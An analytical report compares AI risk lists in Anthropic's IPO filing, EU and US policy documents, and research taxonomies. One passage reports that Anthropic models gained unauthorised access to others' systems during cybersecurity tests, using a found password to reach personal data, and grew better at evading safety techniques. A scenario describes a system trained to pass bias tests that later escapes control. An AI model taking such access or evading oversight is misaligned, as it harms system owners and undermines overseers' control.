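| AI systems act harmfully on their own | Safety incidents, regulation, damaged reputation | Threshold |
| People misuse models for weapons or cyberattacks | Losses if safeguards fail to stop them | Threshold for chemical and biological weapons, none for cyberattacks |
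| AI concentrates power and wealth | Social and geopolitical instability | No threshold, but a recommendation to the industry |
| Data centres use scarce land, water and power | Public opposition, new rules and charges | No entry |
| Another developer has a serious accident | Public backlash and regulation that hit the whole industry | No entry |

Data centres are an example of this filter. Anthropic mentions their effect on land, water and electricity because regulators might respond with new requirements or charges. A region that welcomed data centres and charged nothing for the damage would pose less risk to investors, even if its rivers were in a worse state. A safety framework leaves the subject out because it covers catastrophes that a model could cause.

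Anthropic's usage policy and prospectus cover some of the same misuse but assign responsibility differently. Under the policy, a customer who misuses Claude has broken the rules, while in the prospectus Anthropic tells investors that it could suffer if its safeguards fail to prevent the misuse. Neither account is wrong, but the usage policy alone gives little information about how often the safeguards fail.

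Limits on how customers use AI can protect people outside the company, but they can also become a risk to investors because sales might fall. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government also designated Anthropic a national security risk, and the two sides are still in court. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the dispute could damage its reputation whatever the outcome and lead customers to delay purchases.

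This gives some support to the complaint in Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti thinks AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. The complaint is too strong if it means that Anthropic ignored the risks to everyone else, because the quoted warnings about catastrophe and power do concern them. But the filing includes those warnings because of how the risks could affect the business.

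### Candour, legal protection or promotion

Anthropic might have included its most serious warnings because it believes them, because its lawyers wanted protection from lawsuits, or because dangerous technology sounds valuable. It could have had more than one of these motives, and any of them would have led it to include the sentence about existential risk in the prospectus. That sentence is therefore weak evidence of which motive mattered most, but other features of the document are more useful.

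The length of Anthropic's risk list mainly suggests the work of lawyers. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in IPO filings. In the comparison Mills published, the second-longest list came from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, at 50,400 words. Quantum computers don't raise fears of human extinction, so a company can write a list most of the length of Anthropic's without any such fears.

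The legal explanation also covers the existential warning. Investors could sue after a disaster short of human extinction, and the company's leaders had already spoken publicly about the risk of extinction itself. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that in early September an Anthropic researcher resigned, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10%. After that, a prospectus that omitted the risk could have looked misleading.

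By late September, a draft of Anthropic's IPO filing included the warning, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The timing is consistent with Anthropic adding the warning in response to the resignation, but the company had begun the IPO process months earlier and may have written the passage before the resignation.

The argument that Anthropic's risk warnings are promotional starts with the company's image. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk and potential together are, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by stressing safety. In their letter to investors, the founders say Anthropic was set up to help the world gain AI's benefits while avoiding its dangers. Timing has added to the suspicion. In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*,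 Stan (2026) reported in June that both companies had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for IPOs within the same two weeks.

Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that such warnings are not a scheme to raise share prices. Alexander points out that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers with no commercial stake are about as worried. This is good evidence that the fears are sincere, but weaker evidence about the prospectus, because a sincere belief can also help a company sell shares.

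If promotion had been the main purpose, though, Anthropic would probably have made more of the danger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing, describes existential risk as coming up only briefly and in the passive voice. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted the grandeur of its mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it played down the danger "quite a lot". Mowshowitz is far more worried about AI than most investors are and might find any company's wording too mild, but the warning still takes up very little of the 69,800 words.

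The strongest evidence that companies are being candid is the unflattering detail they disclose. Anthropic reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to others during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. The break-ins might impress a few investors with the models' skill, but the warning about measuring alignment does little to promote the company.

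These entries are more concrete than the boilerplate that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found in the large technology firms' 2024 filings, and in them the company attributes some of the fault to its own products. The law could explain part of this difference. Describing an incident only as a possibility after it has happened could mislead investors, so a company with more incidents has to write a more specific list.

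Anthropic also acknowledges commercial pressure. It says that its success depends on building the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. This is close to competitive dynamics, another risk that none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged. Anthropic's safety framework gives the same pressure as a reason not to promise that it would pause on its own, and its prospectus describes it as a possible cause of incidents and regulation. That the company disclosed the problem in both documents is evidence against the idea that it did so only because of the threat of a lawsuit.

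Amodei's own statements vary more with the audience. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a long essay for general readers, sets out to map the dangers of powerful AI. It also warns against "doomerism", by which Amodei means thinking about these risks in a quasi-religious way. In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans. Amodei changed the subject, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a post by a critic of the company. The critic chose the clip to make a case, and people often answer badly on television. Still, the exchange suggests that documents shareholders can sue over may state Anthropic's view of extinction more plainly than interviews do.

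Comparisons with other AI companies would help to separate the motives. Risk factors filled 38 of the more than 250 pages in the filing by SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. That is about 15%, against 28% for Anthropic, but SpaceX also launches rockets and runs satellites, and a page count doesn't show which AI risks it named.

OpenAI would be a better comparison. It knows about as much as Anthropic about the dangers of frontier models and would face the same securities law, but it has relied less on a reputation for caution. In September, according to Semafor, its lawyers were working on its offering documents. If those documents include similar warnings about catastrophe and power concentration, Anthropic's warnings will look mainly like legal protection. If they don't, Anthropic's warnings will look more like its own choice, though investors would still have to decide whether that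 choice came from candour or commercial judgment.

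## What governments list and what they strike out

Governments publish their own AI risk lists, which can change quickly after an election or a new reading of a statute. They often publish successive versions and explain the revisions, so readers can sometimes see when officials removed an entry and what reason they gave.

### What three governments wrote down

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* sorts eight government documents into the same 45 mid-level categories that it uses for company policies. Two are from the EU (the AI Act and the GDPR), one is from the United States (Biden's 2023 executive order) and five are from China. The comparison is uneven because the European texts are statutes, the American one was mostly a set of instructions to federal agencies, and one of the Chinese texts is a technical standard that sets minimum requirements for testing a model.

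| | EU | United States (2023) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories covered, of 45 | 23 | 16 or 20 | 23 |
| Examples found only there | Exploiting people's age, disability or social situation | Displacing or disempowering workers | Disrupting social order; damaging someone's honour |
| Status | Binding law, with non-binding recitals | Revoked in January 2025 | Largely binding; generative AI services need government approval |

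The researchers give the American total as 16 in their text and 20 in a caption. They also write that all three jurisdictions share seven categories, but then list ten: automated decisions, unsafe autonomous operation, advice in regulated professions, unfair market practices, misrepresentation, violations of specific rights, breaches of privacy, misuse of sensitive data, discrimination, and other crimes. These inconsistencies don't change the pattern, but they make small differences between the counts unreliable.

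Most of those ten are easy to agree on because regulators had rules for them long before chatbots existed. Governments' lists overlap with developers' less than one might expect. All three governments list unfair market practices, but only two of the 13 sets of company policies, both Chinese, included them. The victims are usually a customer's competitors, who have no contract with the developer and no easy way to complain to it.

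The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk (Al-Maamari, 2025, *Between Innovation and Oversight*). It bans uses in the top tier, which include manipulating people through techniques they can't perceive, scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and inferring employees' emotions at work. High-risk uses, such as software for hiring, marking exams or policing, are legal but come with duties. Both tiers describe what people do to others with AI. Neither lists misalignment, which can arise whatever the customer does. Legislators dealt with the most capable models in a separate chapter.

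Even a detailed list of uses can leave companies unsure how their AI systems are classified. Al-Maamari cites a study of more than 100 AI systems by the appliedAI Institute for Europe. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk under the Act, and could not classify the other 40%.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* treats worker protection as unique to Biden's order, but the difference is partly one of wording. The AI Act's high-risk annex covers software that allocates tasks or monitors employees' performance, so European employers have duties when they use it. The order was more distinctive in warning against "harmful labor-force disruptions", since no duty in the AI Act concerns how many jobs AI replaces.

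China's most specific rules are its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. According to Al-Maamari, they require AI-generated content to follow the "Core Socialist Values" and to avoid disrupting economic or social order. A companion standard lists 31 risks that companies must reduce in their training data and output, including gender discrimination and the promotion of ethnic hatred. Another regulation requires an ethics review for algorithms that could mobilise public opinion.

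The EU and US documents do not list disrupting social order, a category that includes subverting state power. An official responsible for political stability may see a chatbot that criticises the government as a hazard, while the person using it may see banning it as the harm.

China's rules show how strongly a binding government list can shape a company's own. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies each covered more than 90% of the categories in the Interim Measures. Some of that overlap would exist anyway, because nearly every developer bans harassment and breaches of privacy, but only these two companies have the political bans. The only categories missing from both policies were unsafe autonomous operation and advice in regulated professions. For these, the companies relied on disclaimers that make users bear the risks of the service.

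Chinese officials also publish a broader, non-binding list, the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee issued it in September 2024 and released a second version a year later. The risks it lists include AI escaping human control and effects on employment. Neither fits easily into the Interim Measures, which mostly govern content that a company can filter. As with the AI Act's recitals, risks that are hard to police appeared first in the text with the least legal force.

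### A map of a thousand documents

Eight documents are a small sample of what governments have written. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, have mapped many more, using AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and proposals. In a pilot, they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had it rate more than 950 documents against the MIT taxonomy, according to CSET. The expanded map covers over 1,000 documents from the archive as of 23 March 2026.

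The five risks the documents covered most often were attacks on AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five they covered least often were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort and culture, power concentration, and environmental harm. The low coverage of power concentration is the most striking, because researchers' lists often mention it and the MIT team's expert panel put it among the worst risks.

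The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an early version of the results, interpreted the pattern as a sign of which topics legislators were willing to give attention to. The current version is more cautious and suggests that topics may differ in how long policymakers have discussed them, whether legal tools exist, and how well they fit established regulatory concepts. Security and privacy, for example, had large bodies of law before AI, but legislators had no statute on conflict between AI agents to copy.

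Most of the archive's documents are American, federal and in English, and many are proposals. In the pilot, the sectors covered most were public administration, scientific research and national security, as one would expect from a government writing largely about its own use of AI. An agency that buys software has good reason to ask whether it is secure and whether it works. The map therefore shows that power concentration gets little coverage in this mostly American set of texts, but not that governments in general neglect it.

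The language model also systematically over-credited documents that use the vocabulary of governance, as almost every law does. The early version of the map warned that the model's understanding of "governance failure" was too weak for the category's high ranking to be reliable. The current version still ranks governance failure second but replaces that warning with a general one about over-attribution, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

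The check against human reviewers was also small. It covered six documents and 24 risk types, or 144 pairs, while the full set of 950 documents has 22,800. An error that was rare in the six could be common in the rest. The low rankings are probably more reliable than the high ones, because a model that tends to overstate thin coverage would have raised the low scores, and they were still low.

A document may also mention a risk without requiring much action on it. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post, scored 21 governance instruments against 29 types of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Economic and societal risks scored close to zero, and the best coverage of risks from frontier models came from companies' voluntary commitments. The scores are one person's judgements, and the rubric rates voluntary standards low by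 design because it reserves its top mark for enforcement. But they suggest that the AI Act's wide gap between naming a risk and requiring anything about it is common elsewhere.

### How discrimination left the EU's mandatory list

Counts like these show what is missing at one moment, but the published drafts of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI show an entry moving from one version to the next.

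The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not list those risks. The Code fills that gap until standards bodies finish their work. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which had nearly 1,000 participants, and the European Commission expected the safety section to matter to only a few providers.

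The first draft of the code of practice, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced them to five by folding automated AI research into loss of human oversight. It also created a second tier of "additional risks for consideration". Signatories had to consider these risks but could decide they were not systemic.

| Risk | Second draft | Third draft (March 2025) |
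|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of human oversight or control | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Optional |
| Privacy | Optional | Optional |
| Environment | Optional | Omitted |

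The drafters said they chose the risks in the second version by starting with the Act's definition of systemic risk, including its link to the most advanced capabilities. They then asked whether the harm could spread quickly, set off other harms, be hard to reverse, or let a few people affect many. Finally, they required that major international frameworks recognise the risk, that model developers be able to assess it, and that somebody had shown that parts of it could be assessed.

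The requirement for international recognition makes omissions self-reinforcing. If few frameworks mention a risk, the Code leaves it out, and the next group of drafters finds one more framework without it. However, the drafters said that signatories could add risks as they became "more defined and actionable".

Discrimination passed all of these tests in the second draft. Its entry covered, for example, models that many organisations use for important decisions, or that pass illegal patterns of bias on to the products built with them. A few months later the drafters moved it to the optional tier. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital-rights nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, says the drafters acknowledged that the optional risks were serious. They argued that these were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or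 other laws", including the GDPR and the EU's rules for online platforms.

In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Torchio and Goodger (2025) place this demotion in the second draft. However, that draft lists discrimination among the risks that signatories commit to treating as systemic.

The legal reason has some basis in the Act. Less advanced models can discriminate too, so on a strict reading the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. The second draft had also attributed discrimination to models' "propensities", or tendencies to behave in certain ways, while it tied cyberattacks and manipulation to capabilities. Once the drafters insisted on a strict link to capabilities, discrimination was the obvious entry to remove.

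But the Act's definition was the same for both drafts, and the second draft had included discrimination under it. Only the drafters' reading of the definition changed. The law can therefore explain why they thought they were allowed to make the change, but not why they made it that winter.

CDT disputes this reading. It argues that the Act ties systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities, so a familiar kind of bias can become systemic when thousands of products inherit it from one model. It adds that the Act's recitals name harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. CDT also cites research on dialect which found that larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that result holds up, some discrimination grows with capability and would pass even the strict test. The research covers only one dialect, though,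 and the drafters could reply that other forms of bias may shrink as models improve.

CDT has a stronger answer to the claim that other laws cover the risk. Most of the AI Act's protections against bias apply to AI systems sold for a particular use, and they cover a general-purpose model only when it is part of such a system. A recruiter's CV screener is high-risk, so its maker has to look for bias. A general chatbot that gave worse career advice to people writing in a minority dialect would probably not be high-risk, so nobody would have to check it for bias. The online-platform law requires only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights.

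The company that builds the CV screener may also struggle to find the cause. CDT points out that the draft required model developers to document how they detected biases in their training data, but not to share that documentation with the companies that build on their models.

The third draft required developers to define levels for each mandatory risk, including one they would treat as unacceptable. It required no such limit for discrimination, which had moved to the optional tier. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the developer had selected, so nobody had to check whether the developer was right to leave out discrimination. CDT overstates the result when it says developers lost "all incentives" to consider fundamental rights, because they can still face lawsuits and bad publicity over biased products.

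Lobbying could also explain the change. Torchio and Goodger report that companies, especially foreign ones, opposed strict measures on both copyright and risk and repeatedly said they might not sign. They also cite a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to Commission meetings and its own workshops. The opening note to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists "provider workshops" as a channel for feedback, along with a survey and the working groups, and says that feedback led to substantial changes.

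No published record shows that a company asked the drafters to remove discrimination in particular. Some companies wanted other entries removed. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the third draft, objected to the remaining mandatory risks and said companies should be able to focus on more immediate concerns without having to predict the technology years ahead. A drafter who only wanted to please Hugging Face would probably have cut the more speculative risks.

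Civil-society groups inside the process had the opposite objection. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which belonged to three of the working groups, said the draft had moved away from protecting fundamental rights. Torchio and Goodger report that other experts in the working groups found the Commission much less open from around the third draft. That secrecy is one reason outsiders can't separate the influence of lobbying from that of legal argument. The US government also tried to influence the Code, but the press report that Torchio and Goodger cite dates from late April 2025, after the drafters had moved discrimination. This makes US pressure a less likely cause of the move, though that pressure may have begun before the report.

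Another possibility is that the drafters kept the risks developers were already addressing. Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control all appeared in the safety frameworks of several large developers. Manipulation appeared in fewer, and OpenAI dropped it from its framework a month after the third draft. The drafters kept it anyway, which suggests they didn't merely copy the companies' lists. A lack of tests doesn't explain well why they dropped discrimination, since researchers had been measuring bias in language models for years.

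The Commission received the final Code on 10 July 2025. According to Torchio and Goodger, the drafters dropped the disputed second tier, along with protections for whistleblowers. The Code kept the four risks that the third draft had left as mandatory for every signatory to assess: cyberattacks, chemical and other such weapons, manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI's governance framework covers the same four. Signatories must also analyse whether other risks, such as major accidents, child sexual abuse material or harm to mental health, are systemic.

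The final text includes fundamental rights as a type of risk that developers must consider. Torchio and Goodger call this a step forward and ask the Commission to add discrimination to the Code's list by name at the next review, due by 2027. Most large Western developers said they would sign the Code, and one refused.

### Three subjects for NIST to delete

The EU Code's drafters gave a legal reason for their change, though there may have been other reasons. The US government said openly that it wanted certain subjects removed.

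President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office and issued his own three days later, titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The revocation removed Biden's warnings about worker surveillance and job quality along with everything else in the order. Trump could have revoked the order while agreeing with half of its principles, so the revocation is weak evidence of his view on any one of them. His government later called for labour agencies to study AI's effects on jobs, in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025.

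The Action Plan was more specific, telling NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide from 2023, "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". In the same passage, the White House explained that AI should be built with freedom of speech in mind and that the federal government should buy AI that reflects truth rather than "social engineering agendas".

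That reason is political, and officials did not present it as anything else. The plan cites no research showing that false information, biased systems or energy use had become less harmful. A supporter of the change could answer that the entries had been political from the start, because what counts as equity or misinformation depends on values as much as on evidence. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) records a formal request for information, three workshops and public comments on two drafts, but this process does not refute that answer, because a committee can share a bias however many people it consults. Still, anyone could challenge those drafts before NIST adopted them, whereas the White House alone gave the instruction to delete the entries.

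How much NIST would have to cut depends on how it reads the instruction. The 2023 framework mentions climate and equity mostly in passing, as when it says that AI can affect "the environment, and the planet". NIST could read the instruction narrowly and change a few sentences, but on a broad reading it might have to reconsider one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, that a system is fair, with harmful bias managed. The instruction names only the framework, but if NIST also applied it to the companion profile on generative AI, three of that document's twelve entries could be affected: harmful bias, the quality of public information, and environmental impacts.

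NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction. In March 2026, eight months after the Action Plan, slides from NIST (2026) listed a revised framework among the agency's plans. In August 2026 its website still described the revision as in progress, and the 2023 text, which covers all three subjects, was still current. NIST has not explained the delay. It may be busy, since the Action Plan names it in more than 25 actions, or the cuts may be harder to make than the instruction implied.

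New work has meanwhile moved towards security. In April 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announced a planned profile for operators of critical infrastructure. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from November, describes a report on incidents that covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents. Misalignment could enter NIST's lists through the "unintended actions" in the incident report.

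In June 2025 the US government renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and competitiveness, according to *US Federal*, a page on the reference site AI Governance Handbook. The centre tests models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. As called for in the Action Plan, it also tests leading Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and it has published a report on how DeepSeek's models advance them.

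A model that repeats state propaganda spreads misleading information, so the government still treats misleading information as a risk, but now only from one foreign source. If officials had dropped misinformation because they thought it minor or impossible to measure, they would have had little reason to commission these tests. The pattern fits the stated reason better, since officials who see labels such as "misinformation" as a licence for censorship at home can still worry about censorship abroad.

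Deleting a subject from a voluntary guide does not change the law on that subject. The *US Federal* page notes that laws against discrimination in employment and credit still apply to AI systems, and Derek Mobley's suit against Workday relies on one of them. The deletion would mainly affect employers who used the NIST framework as a checklist.

A later executive order, of 29 September 2026, made "super intelligence" the official term for artificial intelligence, and NIST began replacing the old term across its publications. Its mission statement still includes a commitment to minimise the technology's "potential negative consequences", so the change of term did not remove any listed risk. The change could still mislead anyone who looks for omissions by keyword, because a search for "AI" alone will miss some American documents from late 2026 onwards.

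### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain had no list to edit, but it made a similar change to the name and remit of its AI Safety Institute. When the government set up the institute in November 2023, it planned to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards, loss of control and effects on society, including bias and the spread of false information.

In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The announcement said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called the change a logical next step that would protect citizens and help the economy grow. He also said the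 institute's work would not change.

Those two statements are hard to reconcile. If the work was to stay the same, the new remit served mainly to tell the public, and perhaps other governments, what the institute was not for. No statute defined the institute's remit, so the law did not require the change, and the government cited no new finding that bias mattered less. Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, so observers could reasonably suspect that ministers wanted to move closer to Washington. But the government had also been promising growth through AI since before Trump took office, which would have been a separate reason for the change.

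The narrower remit also has a more practical defence. Al-Maamari describes how Britain leaves most AI regulation to existing regulators in each sector. Bodies that already enforce equality and data-protection law can therefore handle a biased lending model, but few of them could test whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent. A specialist institute is more useful doing work that nobody else can, and Torchio and Goodger point to the British institute's 250 staff as an example for the EU's much smaller AI Office.

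This defence has the same weakness that CDT found in the EU's reasoning, because other bodies may not cover what the specialist body gives up. Al-Maamari cites a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that the sector-by-sector approach may leave gaps where AI systems are most advanced. A bank regulator can examine a bank's lending model, but it has little access to the general-purpose model underneath, which the specialist body does test.

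In practice the institute has not kept strictly to security. In 2025 its researchers published a large study of how well chatbots change people's political opinions, a subject close to the social effects included in its original plans.

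## Research communities and expert panels

Many AI risk lists by researchers at universities and nonprofits are lopsided, even though these researchers have no customers to police, no shareholders who could sue over an omission and no minister who can change their remit. This suggests that products and legal duties don't cause most of the gaps in AI risk lists. Researchers' lists are uneven partly because the study of AI risk has split into two traditions.

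AI ethics researchers mainly study how systems already in use harm people, such as through discrimination, intrusive data collection and decisions nobody can appeal. AI safety researchers study how to keep increasingly capable systems reliable and under human control, and some of the disasters they want to prevent have never happened.

### One founding list from each tradition

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, the effects of talking to human-like chatbots, and a group covering jobs, unequal access and the environment. All the authors worked at DeepMind, so this founding list of the ethics tradition came from an AI developer.

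The paper covered the operation of language models but not their training, so it left out the working conditions of the people who label training data. It also excluded superintelligence and risks that depended on abilities several years away, and pointed readers to other work on both. It stated these exclusions, so they were choices about scope rather than oversights.

But they didn't require that a risk had already been observed. A 2022 version of the taxonomy, which Slattery and colleagues reproduce, lists ten risks as observed and ten as anticipated. The anticipated risks included help with fraud and with writing code for cyberattacks, and criminals have since used AI for both.

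*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for general readers and published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, sorts risks by cause. It includes only events with "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people". People could use AI maliciously, for instance to make a pathogen. Competition could push companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems. Organisations could have accidents, as at Chernobyl, and AI systems could escape human control.

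That rule admits dangers with no recorded cases. The researchers ask "what could go wrong?" and include scenarios that could not all happen in the same future. But the rule excludes most of what Weidinger and colleagues wrote about, since a chatbot that insults one user or leaks one address doesn't devastate anyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues did consider bias. In one of their stories, a company tests its system for biases copied from the training data, trains it until it passes every test, and later loses control of it.

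In the MIT coding, the two lists share only three of the 24 types: disinformation and surveillance at scale, weapons and cyberattacks, and power concentration. Even that overstates the overlap, because Weidinger and colleagues' entry under power concentration is about who can use language models and benefit from them, while Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a few people using AI to hold power permanently.

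### A broad list from a developer

Weidinger and colleagues, who worked for an AI developer, covered 13 of the MIT types, while Hendrycks and colleagues, who worked for a nonprofit, covered six. If self-interest alone explained omissions, the developer's researchers should have covered fewer.

In 2024 Iason Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a long study of the ethics of advanced AI assistants. It covers 16 types of risk, more than any other document in the first version of the MIT repository, and only three documents added since then cover more. The table compares the three lists on some of the types, including the five that the MIT team's expert panel rated most severe. "No" means that the MIT coders assigned none of a list's entries to that type, though the document may still mention it.

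| MIT risk type | Weidinger and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Gabriel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (top five) | No | No | Yes |
| Competitive dynamics (top five) | No | Yes | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (top five) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power concentration (top five) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False information (top five) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misalignment | No | Yes | Yes |
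| Inequality and unemployment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unfair discrimination | Yes | No | No |
| Environmental harm | Yes | No | No |
| Types covered, of 24 | 13 | 6 | 16 |

The coding sometimes does not count a risk that a paper mentions. For example, it marks inequality and unemployment as missing from the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, although they name mass unemployment as a possible result of companies racing to automate. Their short list includes as many of the five most severe risk types as the longer list by Weidinger and colleagues, so a list's breadth is a poor guide to whether it covers what experts fear most.

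Google sells AI assistants, yet its researchers wrote about assistants putting people out of work and concentrating power. This is good evidence that the company did not want to stop all discussion of these risks. It is weaker evidence about Google's other lists, because a research paper sets no threshold and does not commit the company to any action. Google DeepMind's safety framework has no entry for job loss or concentration of power.

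The employer also doesn't determine how broad a list is. Google DeepMind researchers led a 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks, which covers two types of risk in the MIT coding. The paper's narrow subject explains this better than any change in the company's interests.

Gabriel's study and three taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues all omit competitive dynamics. This shared omission is only weak grounds for suspicion, even though Google is one of the competitors. In the MIT repository, 79% of documents omit the topic, so four picked at random would all omit it about 39% of the time. These four also share authors, which makes their agreement even weaker evidence.

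### How rarely the two traditions meet

Each tradition could still pass on its gaps if its members mainly read one another's work and collaborate among themselves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. They found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

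A language model then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field, and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Papers that scored below 3 on both counted as disengaged, and 95.4% did. Among the other 163 papers, 59 engaged with the other field and tried to join the two, while 32 attacked the other field's framing. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of those 32, some of them arguing that talk of future catastrophe hides harm that AI already does.

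The 95.4% figure sounds worse than it is, because a paper that cites the other field only in passing still counts as disengaged, and about a fifth of the disengaged papers propose ways to make systems robust against attack, which gives them little reason to discuss workplace surveillance. The scoring was also uncertain. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their scores agreed only modestly with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the second comparison was not an independent check.

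The study is more useful for showing which topics each field covers largely alone. Software that manages workers, unequal climate effects, and the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision appear almost entirely in ethics papers. Collusion between AI systems, tampering with a system's reward signal, and AI that improves itself appear almost entirely in safety papers. Someone who reads only safety research before writing a risk list would therefore find little about worker surveillance, even if they recorded every risk they found.

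Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration among AI safety and ethics researchers. They used keywords to label 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, along with their authors, as safety, ethics or mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one group.

Part of that figure comes from the method. Each author's label depends on their papers, including joint ones, so when two people write a safety paper together, both move towards the safety label. The method also labels 51% of these authors as mixed, which suggests that the two groups are not completely separate.

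Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking ethics and safety, and concluded that the links were fragile. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most research networks, so this result shows little about ethics and safety in particular.

Some of the separation is deliberate. Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from the ethics side that attention to unlikely catastrophes draws money and talent away from people AI is harming now. Engineers on the other side complain that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. A researcher who accepts either complaint has a reason to leave the other field's risks off a list, even if they know those risks well. The two fields agree on some subjects, including weak governance, and the few papers that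 discuss racing between developers mostly accept that it undermines safety.

### The International AI Safety Report

The nearest thing to an official expert list is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

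The table compares the two editions. Its information on the first edition comes from the MIT coding, in which that edition covers 11 of the 24 types, and from a note in the second edition.

| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal uses such as fraud; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | Covered | A section each |
| Unreliable systems; loss of control | Covered | A section each |
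| Labour markets | Covered | Own section |
| Human autonomy | No entry | Own section |
| Power concentration | Covered | No section |
| Bias, privacy, environmental harm, copyright | Covered | Out of scope |

The new section on autonomy covers people who trust AI output too readily, lose practice in critical thinking or grow lonelier while using companion apps. Power concentration still appears in a foreword, where India's technology minister names it as one of the challenges the second edition reviews.

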